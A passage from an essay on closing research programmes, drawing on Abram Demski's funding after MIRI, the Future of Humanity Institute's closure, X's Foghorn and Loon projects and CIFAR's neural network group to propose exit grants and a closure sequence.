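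According to his later Manifund funding request, *Understanding Trust*, he had applied to two funders that summer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave him $10,000 while it considered his application, then turned it down. The Long-Term Future Fund had not given him a definite answer when he wrote the request. Readers were contributing about $2,000 a month. He then found a private donor willing to give $100,000, but settling on a way to transfer the money took about six months and some lawyers' fees.

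Demski estimated that funding his work for a full year would cost $144,000, including health insurance, at 60% of the hourly rate he thought he could earn elsewhere. At that rate, five researchers would have cost $720,000 for the year, less than 5% of the reserve MIRI expected to have at the end of 2024. MIRI may have given its departing staff some money privately, but Demski still spent part of the following months looking for jobs and applying for grants.

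Demski continued to work on tiling. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them and can modify itself will always choose to keep them. Updateless decision theory has a simple tiling proof. But Yudkowsky considered it essential that an agent be able to trust its future self without predicting its actions in detail, much as people trust a chess program to win though they can't predict its moves, and the proof doesn't meet this requirement. Demski wanted to combine updateless decision theory with logical uncertainty, so that an agent could trust its future self because it understood how that self would make decisions.

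Demski knew of nobody else still pursuing this line of research, apart from students he planned to take on. He also wrote that many results and ideas were still unpublished, including work from the previous summer with Martin Soto. If he had taken an ordinary job in 2024, much of this would probably have been lost, even though Agent Foundations was MIRI's public agenda.

Demski took on four students in spring 2025, and two became co-authors of his paper *Understanding Trust*. In a second paper that year, he dropped the first paper's simplifying assumption that self-modification is a separate kind of action with guaranteed effects, and instead allowed any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In his January 2026 report, *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he called this an incremental improvement. He had funding for 2025 and 2026 and was looking for more for 2027.

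By 2026 he also had a new host, AFFINE. *Abram Demski*, his profile on the site of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE. The organisation ran its first alignment seminar that year, bringing thirty fellows to the Czech Republic, and Demski was one of the mentors. In Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, the core team asks for two months' pay at the minimum wage, so AFFINE doesn't seem to offer the security MIRI once did.

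His research question had also changed. According to a newer MATS description of his project, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and wants to model something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. He models human scientific and philosophical progress with one reasoner based on logical induction and AI's progress with another, and asks when one reasoner should trust the other.

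The closure may have had one benefit, which is that Demski planned to work more openly. He felt somewhat burned out by secret work at MIRI, where it was unclear to him what would happen if the team found something good enough. He also thought secrecy slowed research considerably by removing outside feedback. But his plan to publish recorded lectures on the agenda went slowly because he disliked listening to himself and found the editing hard. Only two videos were online in January 2026. A funder who wants lectures or notes to survive should probably pay somebody else to edit them.

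The tiling work survived because one researcher accepted lower pay and a private donor came forward. Most of the others who had worked on it moved on.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was an Oxford University research group that studied long-term risks to humanity, including AI. It opened in 2005 with three years of funding and ran for nineteen years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) explains that in 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from raising money and hiring. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

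FHI did not close for lack of money. Open Philanthropy had awarded it £13.3 million in 2018, and much of that remained unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to hire and then froze hiring. The freeze lasted more than three years, during which FHI lost lead researchers and most of its junior ones. A prompt closure, with the same money set aside for salaries and a final write-up, would probably have done less damage than this long uncertainty.

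Anders Sandberg, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for most of its history, wrote its final report with help from colleagues. The university's archive received it four days before the institute closed, according to the record for Future of Humanity Institute (2024). The report covers what FHI studied, what it did badly and what somebody starting a similar institute should consider. Sandberg admits that the institute put too little effort into its relations with the faculty and struggled to replace its informal structure as it grew. He warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete, and the faculty's account would presumably differ.

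The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lost the ability to update its website in 2022, so a separate site now preserves its papers. The institute's *Archived Papers* lists 26 technical reports, including the final one, and 13 other papers that were unavailable elsewhere or very hard to find. Publishers already preserved most of FHI's books and articles, so the archive mattered for short or unusual work that no journal had printed.

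FHI's ideas also spread through its people. Its largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The team kept its staff and subject together, so it did not need a final report to explain its work. FHI also hired people on two- or three-year contracts and offered only about 30% of them an extension, so its researchers were taking its ideas elsewhere long before it closed.

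One member quoted in the report thinks nobody could recreate FHI by copying its structure, because it depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. If so, even an excellent write-up can preserve only part of what a research group knows.

### Foghorn's price target

Foghorn was an attempt to make carbon-neutral fuel from seawater at X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects. It began in 2013, after an employee read a paper by the scientist Matthew Eisaman, who soon joined the team. Hannun, who led the team, describes in *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel* (2016) how they set a "kill metric" at the start. Fuel could sell for $8 a gallon in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia. The team allowed $3 for distribution, marketing and profit, which left $5 for production. They would stop if they could not expect to reach that production cost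 within five years.

Half of the team's work was estimating costs. An engineer who had built cost models for oil refineries made sure the estimates included maintenance, labour, taxes and overheads. The prototype made fuel, but after about two years Hannun concluded that the team would not reach $5 in time, and she ended the project.

Hannun still found the decision difficult, because a breakthrough might always have been close. But unlike the executives in the product-withdrawal experiment, she followed her own stopping rule. It probably helped that the rule was stated as a price, that an experienced engineer had checked the model behind it, and that she could move to another project.

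The price target also made publishing the failure more useful. X's *The Foghorn Collection* confirms that the team released its research and analysis in 2016 to help others looking for a carbon-neutral fuel. Hannun said the fuel needed cheaper hydrogen from renewable energy and cheaper extraction of carbon dioxide. An outsider can check whether either has become cheaper and redo the calculation with the new cost.

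*Indirect ocean capture of atmospheric CO2* (Eisaman, Rivest and colleagues, 2018) suggests how far away the target was. It used data from a prototype to estimate the cost of removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere by way of seawater. In the cheapest arrangement, beside a desalination plant, the likely cost was $604 per metric ton of avoided emissions, and the best case was $373. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and removing that much would cost about $5.40 at the likely rate and $3.30 at the best. The likely figure is more than the whole target, even without the cost of hydrogen. The comparison is rough because running the process causes some emissions of its own, so avoiding a ton of emissions costs more than extracting a ton of carbon dioxide.

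Eisaman later co-founded Ebb, a company that treats salty waste from desalination plants so that the ocean can absorb more carbon dioxide. Ebb (2025) announced that Google had agreed to pay for the removal of 3,500 tons. The company's founding can't be credited to Foghorn's published record, because Eisaman already knew what Foghorn had learned and didn't need X to publish it. In *Interview With Ebb Carbon Founder Ben Tarbell* (Schulz, 2022), Eisaman's co-founder traced the company to Eisaman's wider research over the previous decade.

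### Loon's balloons

Alphabet's Loon, which tried to provide internet access from balloons about 20 kilometres up, offers better evidence that strangers can use a closed programme's records. X's *The Loon Collection* contains data from nearly 2,100 flights between August 2011 and May 2021. The balloons recorded temperature, pressure and wind every 60 seconds, mainly to help the team steer them. X's *Keeping Loons Legacy Aloft* (2021) announced the release in September, four months after the last flight.

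Outside scientists later added Loon's wind data to an archive for comparing wind measurements from satellites, aircraft, weather balloons and other sources, a purpose that had little to do with internet access. *System for Analysis of Wind Collocations (SAWC)* (2023) lists Loon's measurements for the whole period from 2011 to 2021. People who have never met Loon's engineers can use the data because each wind speed comes with a time and a place.

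X also released the *Loon Library*, a long technical account with chapters on the balloons, communications equipment and the reasons behind the design. It includes unfinished projects, such as an airship and a system for managing air traffic in the stratosphere. X promised not to enforce 270 patents and patent applications against people who used them, and transferred other patents to companies still working in the field. Another X project, Taara, continued the work on Loon's optical links, which used light to carry data between balloons.

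A theory group has no wind measurements to release, but it may have proofs and rejected definitions that others can use. A machine-checked proof has every step written in a standard form, so a stranger can test it and build on it. A list of rejected definitions is also useful if it includes a counterexample to each one. ARC's account of the definition it rejected could save another group from proposing it again.

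### Keeping a small group together

A funder may not need to close an agenda completely. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began supporting a small group of researchers working on neural networks, which most of the machine learning field then considered unpromising. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto led the group, and its members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Because universities already paid the members' salaries, the group cost only a few hundred thousand dollars a year, mostly for meetings and modest research support.

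In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a method for training neural networks with many layers, and interest in the field began to recover. In 2012 Hinton and two students used a deep neural network to win a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award.

The Canadian network is famous because neural networks succeeded. A small programme that kept ten people in touch for a decade and produced nothing would probably be forgotten, so the example is very weak evidence of how often such support works. At $400,000 a year, a ten-year programme costs $4 million. Each revival of an important field would therefore cost $40 million if one in ten such programmes succeeded, or $400 million if one in a hundred did. To find the true rate, somebody would have to list the unpopular agendas that received small grants in the early 2000s and trace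 what happened to each.

Neural networks might have recovered without the Canadian money, though perhaps more slowly. Faster graphics chips and large collections of labelled images made the 2012 result possible, and a Swiss group had already won image-recognition contests with similar methods. The programme probably helped most by keeping experienced people in contact until the hardware and data improved.

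Under the stopping rule, shrinking a programme instead of closing it makes sense only if speed falls by a smaller proportion than cost. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and λ = 0.25, the threshold for continuing was 0.04. Suppose the funder cuts the cost to a tenth. If the group keeps a fifth of its speed, the threshold falls to 0.1 / (0.05 × 100) = 0.02, so the smaller programme can be worth continuing after the full one is not. If it keeps only a twentieth, the threshold rises to 0.08, and the smaller programme should stop sooner than the full one.

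That condition is easier to meet when members have university posts. Three independent researchers at Demski's rate would cost $432,000 a year, excluding meetings, which is about as much as the whole Canadian network costs. A foundation could reduce this by helping one or two of them find academic jobs, though such jobs are scarce because few departments recognise the field.

### How an exit grant can work

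The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gradually reduces its support for scientists it drops, which gives them time to finish experiments and apply elsewhere. In 2021, Open Philanthropy instead turned its criminal justice programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, with about $50 million to spend over three and a half years. It preferred to put its own money into causes where it expected a larger benefit per dollar, but it left the programme's staff in place and gave them time to attract other donors.

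The Hughes arrangement suits an individual with an employer, while a team that will lose its institutional home needs something more like Open Philanthropy's. Either kind of recipient should know that the grant will not lead to a renewal. Otherwise the recipient has a reason to spend it trying once more to change the funder's mind.

Demski's search for funding suggests that an exit grant should last closer to twelve months than six. He lost his post at the end of June 2024 and had found a donor by about December, but the money didn't arrive until around the middle of 2025. A six-month grant would have run out before then, while a twelve-month grant would have covered most of the gap. One case is a weak basis for a general rule, but grant applications to large funders often take months too.

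An exit grant should pay for the write-up first and the job search second. A researcher who finds a new post in the second month may leave at once, and the new employer has little reason to pay for a write-up of another organisation's failed project. The funder can protect the write-up by reserving part of the grant for it and letting the researcher keep that part after starting a new job.

### The order of a closure

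The table sets out a sequence for a small theory group with a year of exit funding.

| Step | When | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the group, with the reason and the end date | Before the year begins | Losses at FHI during its long freeze |
| Write up results and failed attempts | Months 1–4 | Foghorn and FHI did this, but later use is hard to trace |
| Deposit papers, proofs, code and data with an outside archive | By month 6 | Outside scientists used Loon's data |
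| Help people find new hosts | Months 3–12 | Demski, Eisaman and FHI's governance team continued their work |
| Publish conditions for reopening | With the write-up | Almost none |

The evidence is best for archiving data in a standard form, because the people who used Loon's measurements had no part in collecting them. There is more evidence for keeping people in work, but it comes from those who continued, such as Eisaman. For each of them, several other scientists may have left a cancelled project and never returned to the subject. No study cited here compares similar programmes that closed with and without these steps.

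A group that learns early that its funding may end will first lose the people with the best alternatives, who may also be the ones who understand the work best. FHI had years of warning but couldn't replace the researchers who left. The funder should therefore announce the decision and the exit money together, so that researchers can stay to finish the write-up without risking their income.

Conditions for reopening a programme take little effort to write, but a funder easily forgets them. DeepMind's team said what might bring it back to sparse autoencoders, and Foghorn's price target could serve the same purpose, but neither group named anyone to check whether the condition had been met. DARPA resumed speech research years after Harpy, but not because anyone had met a condition from 1976. A foundation that closes its theorem project could name the missing step in the proof, ask someone outside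 the group to test the best available AI prover on that step each year, and set aside a few thousand dollars for the work.
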